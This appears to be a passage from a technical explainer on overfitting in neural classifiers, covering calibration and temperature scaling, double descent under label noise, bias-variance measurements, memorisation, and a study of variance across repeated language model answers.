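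The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a network. For a whole network it is an analogy, though the weights in the CIFAR-10 experiment did grow roughly logarithmically, by about 2.2 on average for each doubling of the training time. The direction of the weights also depends on the training method. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did not reach the maximum-margin separator in the paper's simulation. Squared loss doesn't make the weights grow without limit, because finite scores can fit the training labels exactly.

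### A worked example

Suppose that 95% of test cases have $v=1$ and the other 5% have $v=-1$, and that further training only multiplies every score by $s$. The mean logistic loss is

$$0.95\ln(1+e^{-s})+0.05\ln(1+e^{s})=\ln(1+e^{-s})+0.05\,s .$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the scores grow, and the second increases forever.

| Scale $s$ | Stated probability of the predicted class | Mean logistic loss | Mean squared error of the probabilities | Error rate |
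|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.363 | 0.095 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.199 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 5% |

The slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\sigma(s)-0.95$, where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class. The loss is therefore lowest when this probability equals 0.95, the share of predictions that are correct, which happens at $s=\ln 19\approx2.94$. At this scale the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies.

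At $s=10$ the predicted chance of a mistake is about 1 in 22,000, while the actual chance is 1 in 20. Beyond $s\approx13.9$ the loss is above 0.693, which is the loss from always giving both classes a probability of 1/2, even though the classifier is still right in 95% of cases.

The squared error of the same probabilities rises only from 0.0475 at the best scale to a limit of 0.05. Squared error can't exceed 1 for any case, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so test cross-entropy can rise steeply while the squared error of the probabilities rises only slightly.

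### What the larger outputs damage

Guo and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into 15 bins by the probability the network assigned to the predicted class. For each bin, they computed the gap between the average probability and the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. On CIFAR-100 it was 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, although the deeper network was more accurate.

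Making networks deeper or wider worsened their calibration. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved it, and calibration kept improving as the penalty increased past the strength that gave the best accuracy. This fits the growing-output explanation, since the penalty limits how far the scores can grow.

Poor calibration harms any decision that depends on more than the predicted class. For example, the bank whose unequal costs put its threshold at 4/5 should refuse an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.7. If training has made the scores three times too large, the predicted probability is 0.93 and the bank lends. With a threshold of 1/2, the larger scores would not have changed the decision.

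Deciding when to abstain also depends on calibration. A medical system might pass a case to a doctor whenever its predicted probability is below 0.99. In the worked example, this rule would send every case to a doctor at the calibrated scale and none at $s=10$, even though one prediction in twenty is wrong.

Multiplying all the scores by the same number does not change how cases rank by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are more. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes and almost zero for two others, and a second input has 0.55 for one class and 0.15 for each of the other three. Doubling the scores raises the top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.82, so the second prediction becomes more confident than the first.

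Newer models are often better calibrated before fine-tuning. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2020 to 2023, including *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), in which large models gave fairly well calibrated probabilities after a single pass over a very large data set. A model trained on each example only once has little opportunity to memorise it. Fine-tuning usually repeats a small data set several times, and the paper also cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which models lost their calibration at this stage.

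### Rescaling the outputs after training

If the scores are too large by a common factor, dividing them by that factor repairs the probabilities. Temperature scaling does this with a single number $T$, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the error rate can't change. Guo and colleagues found that this simple method usually worked as well as more complicated ones, or better:

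| Data set and network | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet with 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), DenseNet with 161 layers | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Reuters news articles, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The Reuters network was already well calibrated. A method that fits a matrix of numbers instead of a single number overfitted the held-out data, which raised the CIFAR-100 network's error from 16.5% to 25.5%.

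Berta and colleagues explain what rescaling can repair by splitting cross-entropy into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that remains after replacing each output with the true class frequencies among cases that receive that output. It measures how poorly the outputs separate the classes. In the worked example it is 0.199 at every scale. Calibration error is the rest of the loss, 0.165 at $s=1$, almost zero at $s=3$ and 0.302 at $s=10$.

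Temperature scaling, which multiplies all scores by a single number, provably removes all the calibration error when the inputs form two equally common, normally distributed clusters with the same spread and the classifier is better than chance. In this case, the scores are calibrated when their variance within a cluster is twice the absolute value of their average there. Real scores need not follow this pattern, so temperature scaling usually leaves some calibration error.

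The two parts of the loss also reach their lowest points at different times in training. When Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimised neither part. They recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then rescaling the outputs. This usually gave a lower final test loss on images and larger tabular data sets, including for boosted decision trees, but the results were noisier on small data sets. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) also recommends tracking the rescaled loss.

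The rescaled loss distinguishes harmless growth in the outputs from damage to the classifier. In the training run that *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes, refinement error stayed fairly flat and accuracy constant, so calibration error caused the whole rise in validation loss. If the rescaled loss also rises, the outputs separate the classes less well, and rescaling them cannot fix this.

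Ruan and colleagues found damage of this second kind in their fine-tuned language model. On six mathematics test sets from outside the training distribution, its average accuracy was 60.2% after three epochs and 58.1% after ten. Longer training gave a small advantage on GSM8K, but adding a harmless opening sentence to the prompts reversed it, and accuracy averaged 74.1% after three epochs and 72.4% after ten. The ten-epoch model also did worse when another model picked the best of several sampled answers. Raising that model's sampling temperature, which divides the scores as temperature scaling does, did not close the gap. Averaging the weight changes from the two stages worked better, reaching 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six outside sets.

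### Poggio's argument and the objections to it

In *Theory of Deep Learning III*, Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) used Soudry's theorem to argue that classification is less prone to overfitting than regression. They note that a linear model trained on squared loss usually has a best stopping time, after which its loss on new cases gets worse. A classifier trained to the end instead approaches the maximum-margin separator. If few inputs lie near the boundary between the classes (Tsybakov's low-noise condition), this separator should still make few mistakes.

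*Theory IIIb* extends the argument to deep networks. Poggio and colleagues argue that close to a solution with zero training loss, the network trains like a linear model, so each layer approaches the smallest weights that fit the data, up to a scale factor. A deep network can have many such solutions, each with the maximum margin only in its own neighbourhood. The proof adds a tiny weight penalty and lets it shrink to zero, and it assumes smooth units, which most networks don't have. Poggio and colleagues say they explain why test error does not grow with network size, but not why it is low.

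A large margin does not guarantee a low error rate, as Muthukumar and colleagues found in linear models and Breiman found with the boosting algorithm arc-gv. The low-noise condition also protects less than the argument needs, because it limits only the harm from small errors in the estimated probabilities, and a model that memorises wrong labels makes large errors. The single-nearest-neighbour rule, for example, copies wrong labels however much data it has, even when the condition holds in its strongest form.

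*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct counterexample. It studies linear classifiers with normally distributed features and labels that the features don't fully determine. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, stopping training at a suitable time brought both the logistic loss and the error rate on new cases close to their best possible values. Both got worse once the classifier fitted every training label.

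Their theorems show the same contrast. If training stops at the best time, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. If training never stops, the logistic loss on new cases goes to infinity and the probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount. When only a few features matter and the total number of features is of order $n\ln n$, every classifier that fits all $n$ training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from a thousand examples to a million reduces this lower bound by only 29%. The best stopping time depends on the true distribution, which is unknown, so it has to be estimated from validation data.

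Rescaling can't remove this excess error, because it leaves every decision unchanged. The true probability in this model passes smoothly through 1/2, so few inputs lie near the threshold and Tsybakov's condition holds with exponent 1. The result is consistent with the benign overfitting in Muthukumar's model, where the number of features grows much faster than $n\ln n$ and the classifier can spread the memorised noise over them. But it means that growing outputs aren't always the only reason test loss rises. The CIFAR-10 curves aren't enough to tell how often the decisions get worse too, because that data set has few wrong labels for a network to memorise.

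## Experiments that vary network size and label noise

Researchers have tested when overfitting raises the error rate by deliberately mislabeling some examples in data sets such as CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network and counting mistakes on new examples.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing their settings. Training took only slightly longer than usual. The table shows accuracy for networks without weight decay or other explicit regularization.

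| Network | Training, true labels | New images, true labels | Training, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional, small version) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

All three networks fitted the true labels perfectly, but their error rates on new images ranged from 14% to 48%. They also fitted random labels almost perfectly, but then their error rate on new images was 90%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can reproduce any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs. For 1,000 loan applicants with 20 recorded facts each, that is 2,020 parameters.

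Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a network limited to simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels. Such a limit therefore can't explain why the same networks do well with true labels.

Completely random labels can't show how much memorisation harms accuracy, because no classifier could beat 90% error on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced each label, with probability $p$, by a class drawn at random from all ten. At $p=0.5$, 55% of the labels are still right and each wrong class accounts for 5%. The true class remains the most common label for every $p$ below 1, so the Bayes classifier makes the same decisions as it would without the noise. The networks fitted the corrupted labels perfectly at every noise level, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as $p$ approached 1.

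Error rates can therefore be much higher when a network fits noise. But memorisation may not explain the whole rise, since any learner does worse when fewer of its labels are informative. To separate the two effects, experiments need to compare networks of different sizes, or the same network at different stages of training, on the same noisy data.

### Making the network larger

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*) trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They shrank the images to 100 pixels and used no regularization. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to classify all 50,000 training digits correctly. Test error kept falling as they added more units, even when the network had more weights than training examples, although the extra units should have increased overfitting.

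To rule out the possibility that larger networks simply represent the digits better, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on all the digits and replaced every label with that network's prediction. Four units could now represent the labels exactly, yet test error still fell as networks grew past the size needed for zero training error. When they randomly changed 5% of these labels and trained on only 2,000 examples, they again saw no significant overfitting from the extra units. This experiment compares larger networks with smaller ones, so it does not show that the wrong labels did no harm. The 5% noise level is also low.

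A network with 32 hidden units has only 3,520 weights by their count. It can classify 50,000 digits correctly because it only has to give the right class the highest score. Zero squared loss requires matching ten exact output values per digit, which generally takes about as many parameters as there are values, here 500,000.

### The peak where a model just fits

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, scored the same models under both losses. They coded classes as 0s and 1s and minimised squared loss on image, speech and text data. One model passed each input through a fixed set of random waves and learned only the weight on each wave. With 10,000 MNIST training digits, test performance improved and then worsened as the number of waves approached 10,000, the point where the model could just fit every training value.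 At that point the classifier had no predictive ability. With more waves, it eventually became more accurate than the best of the small models.

This pattern is called double descent. For a small neural network trained on 4,000 digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), which is one parameter for each output value the network had to match.

Linear regression has the same peak, and its mathematics explains why. Suppose a bank has $n$ past applicants and $d$ independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. The quantity to predict equals one of these features, and the bank's training records of it contain noise with variance $\tau^2$. If the bank uses least squares, and the smallest coefficients when many sets fit, the expected squared estimation error is

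$$\frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ for } d<n-1,\qquad 1-\frac nd+\frac{\tau^2 n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ for } d>n+1 .$$

Both expressions become very large as $d$ approaches $n$. When $d = n$, only one set of coefficients fits the training data exactly, and those coefficients usually have to be huge to reproduce the noise. With many more features, many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and the method can pick one with small values.

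If the bank only wants the sign of the quantity, the formula for survival and contamination gives the approximate error rate. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\tau^2=0.25$:

| Number of features | Squared estimation error | Error rate for the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 900 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 990 | 27.5 | 44% |
| 1,100 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 41% |

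Squared error and the error rate peak at the same number of features. Between 500 and 990 features, squared error grows 110-fold, while the error rate only triples because it can't go much above 50%. The recovery past the peak is incomplete because every added feature is irrelevant and the fit treats it the same as the true one. In Belkin's experiments, by contrast, adding waves let the model find smoother functions that suited the data.

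*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same peak when the number of training examples grows. If the bank uses 1,000 features, increasing the training set from 500 to 900 examples raises the squared error from 0.75 to 2.4, but the error rate only from about 30% to 33%.

### Label noise and the size of the peak

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) looked for the peak in the error rates of modern networks trained on cross-entropy. The experiments varied the width of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and trained each version for 4,000 epochs. At 10% label noise, each training label had a 10% chance of being replaced by a wrong class.

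| Data set | Label noise | Peak as the network gets wider | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | no, only a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |

More noise made the peak higher and moved it towards larger networks, because noisy labels are harder to fit. The CIFAR-100 result shows that the peak can occur without deliberately added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues treat label noise as a stand-in for any pattern that the network can't represent well. Labels that followed a rule too complicated for the network to learn would act as noise, although the Bayes classifier could predict them perfectly.

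Error rates in such experiments also depend on whether the test labels contain noise. If 15% of CIFAR-10 test labels are wrong, a classifier that misclassifies a share $e$ of the images has a measured error rate of $0.15+0.833e$, so a true error rate of 10% would be measured as 23%.

Training time has a similar effect. With noisy labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was below the earlier minimum. For a medium-sized network that could barely fit its training set, the error rose and did not fall again, so stopping early worked best. These rises are the clearest evidence in these experiments that fitting noise raises the error rate, because the network and the data stay the same throughout training.

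Nakkiran and colleagues defined a network's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which its training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. They hypothesized that increasing this complexity should reduce test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may increase test error when the two are close. The hypothesis is hard to refute because they have no principled definition of "nearly zero" or "close". It did predict that more data can be useless or harmful. For some network sizes, quadrupling the CIFAR-10 training data did not reduce the error rate, and in a translation task, 4.5 times as many samples increased some models' test loss.

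The peak in test error usually disappears if training stops at the best moment, though it remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added label noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, and suggests that common training practices such as early stopping may be the reason. Double descent still appears in small controlled tasks. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, with some wrong answers in the training data. Test error peaked for every activation function, noise level and optimiser tried. Beyond the peak, larger models made fewer mistakes and had lower test cross-entropy, even though they had fitted all the wrong answers.

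Part of the dispute over double descent is about what "larger" means. Belkin's random-forest experiment measures complexity by the number of leaves per tree until the trees fit the training data, and by the number of trees after that. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured double descent in squared error on CIFAR-10 and estimated how many parameters each network effectively used. The functions learned by networks with more weights were not necessarily more complex on unseen images. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly argues that larger models past the peak fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible. If so, the second descent is compatible with the old rule that simpler functions predict better.

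### Measuring bias and variance in networks

If variance causes the peak in test error, averaging several networks should help most at the peak, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that it does. To measure variance directly, researchers train the same network on several training sets and compare its outputs.

Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, found that both bias and variance fell as networks got wider. Neal also separated two sources of variance, the random choice of training data and the random starting weights. If $S$ is the training set and $I$ the starting weights, the law of total variance gives

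$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)=\underbrace{E_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_I(\hat f\mid S)\big]}_{\text{starting weights}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(E_I[\hat f\mid S]\big)}_{\text{training data}} .$$

Suppose one training set gives estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 from two sets of starting weights, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The variance from starting weights is 0.01, the variance from training data is 0.0225, and the total is 0.0325. In Neal's experiments, starting weights contributed a good deal of the variance in small networks. The total variance was much lower in large networks, and most of it came from the training data. Neal also re-examined the 1992 experiments by Geman and colleagues and concluded that they did not give strong evidence that variance grows with network size.

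Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found a more complicated pattern. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two random halves, trained a 34-layer ResNet on each, and repeated this with three different splits. With two networks, the variance estimate for an image is half the squared distance between their output probabilities. If the networks give the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 in a two-class problem, the estimate is $(0.04+0.04)/2=0.04$, even though both predict the same class. Yang and colleagues calculated the squared bias by subtracting the variance from the total squared error, so their bias estimate includes any label noise.

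Bias fell steadily as the networks got wider, while variance first rose and then fell. Bias was much larger than variance, so the total squared error fell throughout. Replacing some labels with random classes raised the variance, and with enough noise the hump in variance produced double descent in the total error. Neal's graphs also sometimes showed an early hump in variance, so the two studies are compatible.

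The main experiment trained networks with squared loss, which isn't the usual choice. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with cross-entropy on sets of 10,000 images, using Pfau's decomposition. Bias again fell and variance again rose and then fell, but the total loss now rose before it fell. Their estimator for cross-entropy overstates bias and understates variance, although the curves kept the same shape when the researchers added more splits.

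Both studies plot squared-loss bias and variance next to error rates, because the error rate doesn't split cleanly into bias and variance. A bound like the plug-in bound relates squared loss to the error rate, and Neal's thesis includes a proof of one. But the two curves can still move differently, and a theoretical model that Yang and colleagues solved exactly shows how.

The model is a network with $d$ inputs and $p$ hidden units with fixed random weights, trained on unlimited data. With almost no regularization and $\gamma=p/d\le1$, the squared bias is $(1-\gamma)^2$ and the variance is $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, which is largest at $\gamma=1/2$. All of this variance comes from the random hidden weights. If the sign of the network's output is the predicted class, the survival and contamination formula gives an error rate of $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt\gamma$.

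| Hidden units per input | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error | Error rate for the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3/4 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 17% |

Variance rises from the first row to the second while the error rate falls, because the share of the signal the network keeps grows faster than the noise around it. A peak in measured variance is therefore not evidence that the error rate also peaks.

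### Where memorised wrong labels do harm

Memorised wrong labels affect a network's predictions more in some parts of the input space than in others. In the experiments of *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small networks fitted mostly the correctly labelled images and almost none of the wrong labels. Large networks fitted all the wrong labels, and they also confidently predicted the wrong label for inputs close to each mislabelled image. In the 2026 arithmetic study, small models likewise often gave the true answer where the training label was wrong.

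Large networks can still have the lower error rate if few new cases fall close to a mislabelled example. But someone who can alter the inputs may be able to move them close to one. Sanyal and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks that fit wrong labels can classify ordinary images accurately and still be vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to the images.

A calculation with ten input variables shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the network is wrong inside a small ball around each mislabelled example, and the balls together cover one millionth of the input space. They then add almost nothing to the error rate. An attacker who can shift any input by twice a ball's radius can reach a ball from anywhere within three radii of its centre. That region has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ times the ball's volume, so if the regions don't overlap, about 6% of inputs are open to attack.

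Mallinar and colleagues classed the networks they trained on noisy labels as tempered, meaning that some excess error remains as the data grow. Experiments with a fixed training set can't show whether a method is tempered or benign, because a benign method, whose excess error eventually vanishes, may also have a high error rate at 50,000 examples. The steady rise in error in Zhang's experiment is therefore compatible with either.

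Networks can also overfit harmfully when every label is right. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed inputs with two parts. One part contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the class, and the other is pure noise. The Bayes error is zero. But if the pattern is weak compared with the noise, a two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise, which brings its training loss close to zero. They proved that its error rate on new cases stays at 24% or more.

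Huang and colleagues also proved that flipping a small random share of the labels at each training step fixes this. Because the flips change every time, the network can't memorise them, and they keep disrupting its memorisation of the noise while it learns the pattern. The training loss stays high, but the error rate approaches zero if the number of input variables is large compared with the square of the number of examples. In a test on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, random flipping helped more as the images got noisier.

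### When memorising helps

Feldman argued in 2020 that a learner may need to memorise examples to reach the lowest error rate, because real data contain many rare types of case. Suppose a bank has 10,000 past applicants, and 1,000 rare types each make up one applicant in 10,000. About 37% of these types appear exactly once in the bank's file. If the general rule is wrong for the types that appear once, a learner that ignores lone exceptions misclassifies about 3.7% of new applicants, and memorising the exceptions avoids these errors.

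A lone exception and a wrong label look the same in the data, so the learner has to memorise both or neither. If the file has as many wrong labels as lone exceptions, memorising both still improves accuracy on new applicants as long as each wrong label causes a wrong prediction for fewer than one new applicant in 10,000. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on image networks, also in 2020, and found that accuracy on new images fell when they removed memorised examples from the training set.

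### Repeated answers from one language model

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use bias and variance to study whether AI models fail consistently or erratically. They ask each commercial or open-weight model the same question at least 30 times, without retraining it, and measure bias and variance over the answers. On multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, they use ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and draw three answers for each. They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

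The models' errors were more erratic on questions where they reasoned for longer. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy. When several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts.

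Hägele and colleagues use cross-entropy for their main results and squared error for some of the tests. The zero-one version is only in an appendix because it uses Domingos's decomposition, which subtracts variance where the model's usual answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and another 30% of the time. Its average error rate is 0.45, but its average bias of 0.5 and average variance of 0.25 add up to 0.75. With the signs from Domingos's decomposition, variance contributes $(0.2-0.3)/2=-0.05$, so its share of the error would be −11%. The paper therefore reports zero-one bias and variance separately, without computing a share.

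With four options, even the signed formula isn't exact, because when the usual answer is wrong, a different answer may be wrong too. Cross-entropy avoids the sign problem but is very sensitive to stated probabilities of zero. The study replaces zeros with about $10^{-12}$, so a single answer that rules out the correct option has a loss of 27.6. All three versions gave qualitatively similar results, which makes it less likely that these choices explain the findings.

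This variance differs from the variance over training sets that Friedman and Domingos analysed, so it can't show whether a model has overfitted. If a model has memorised a wrong answer and repeats it every time, the study counts the whole error as bias. The same model might have answered correctly if trained on data without that wrong answer, and the classical analysis would then count the error as variance.
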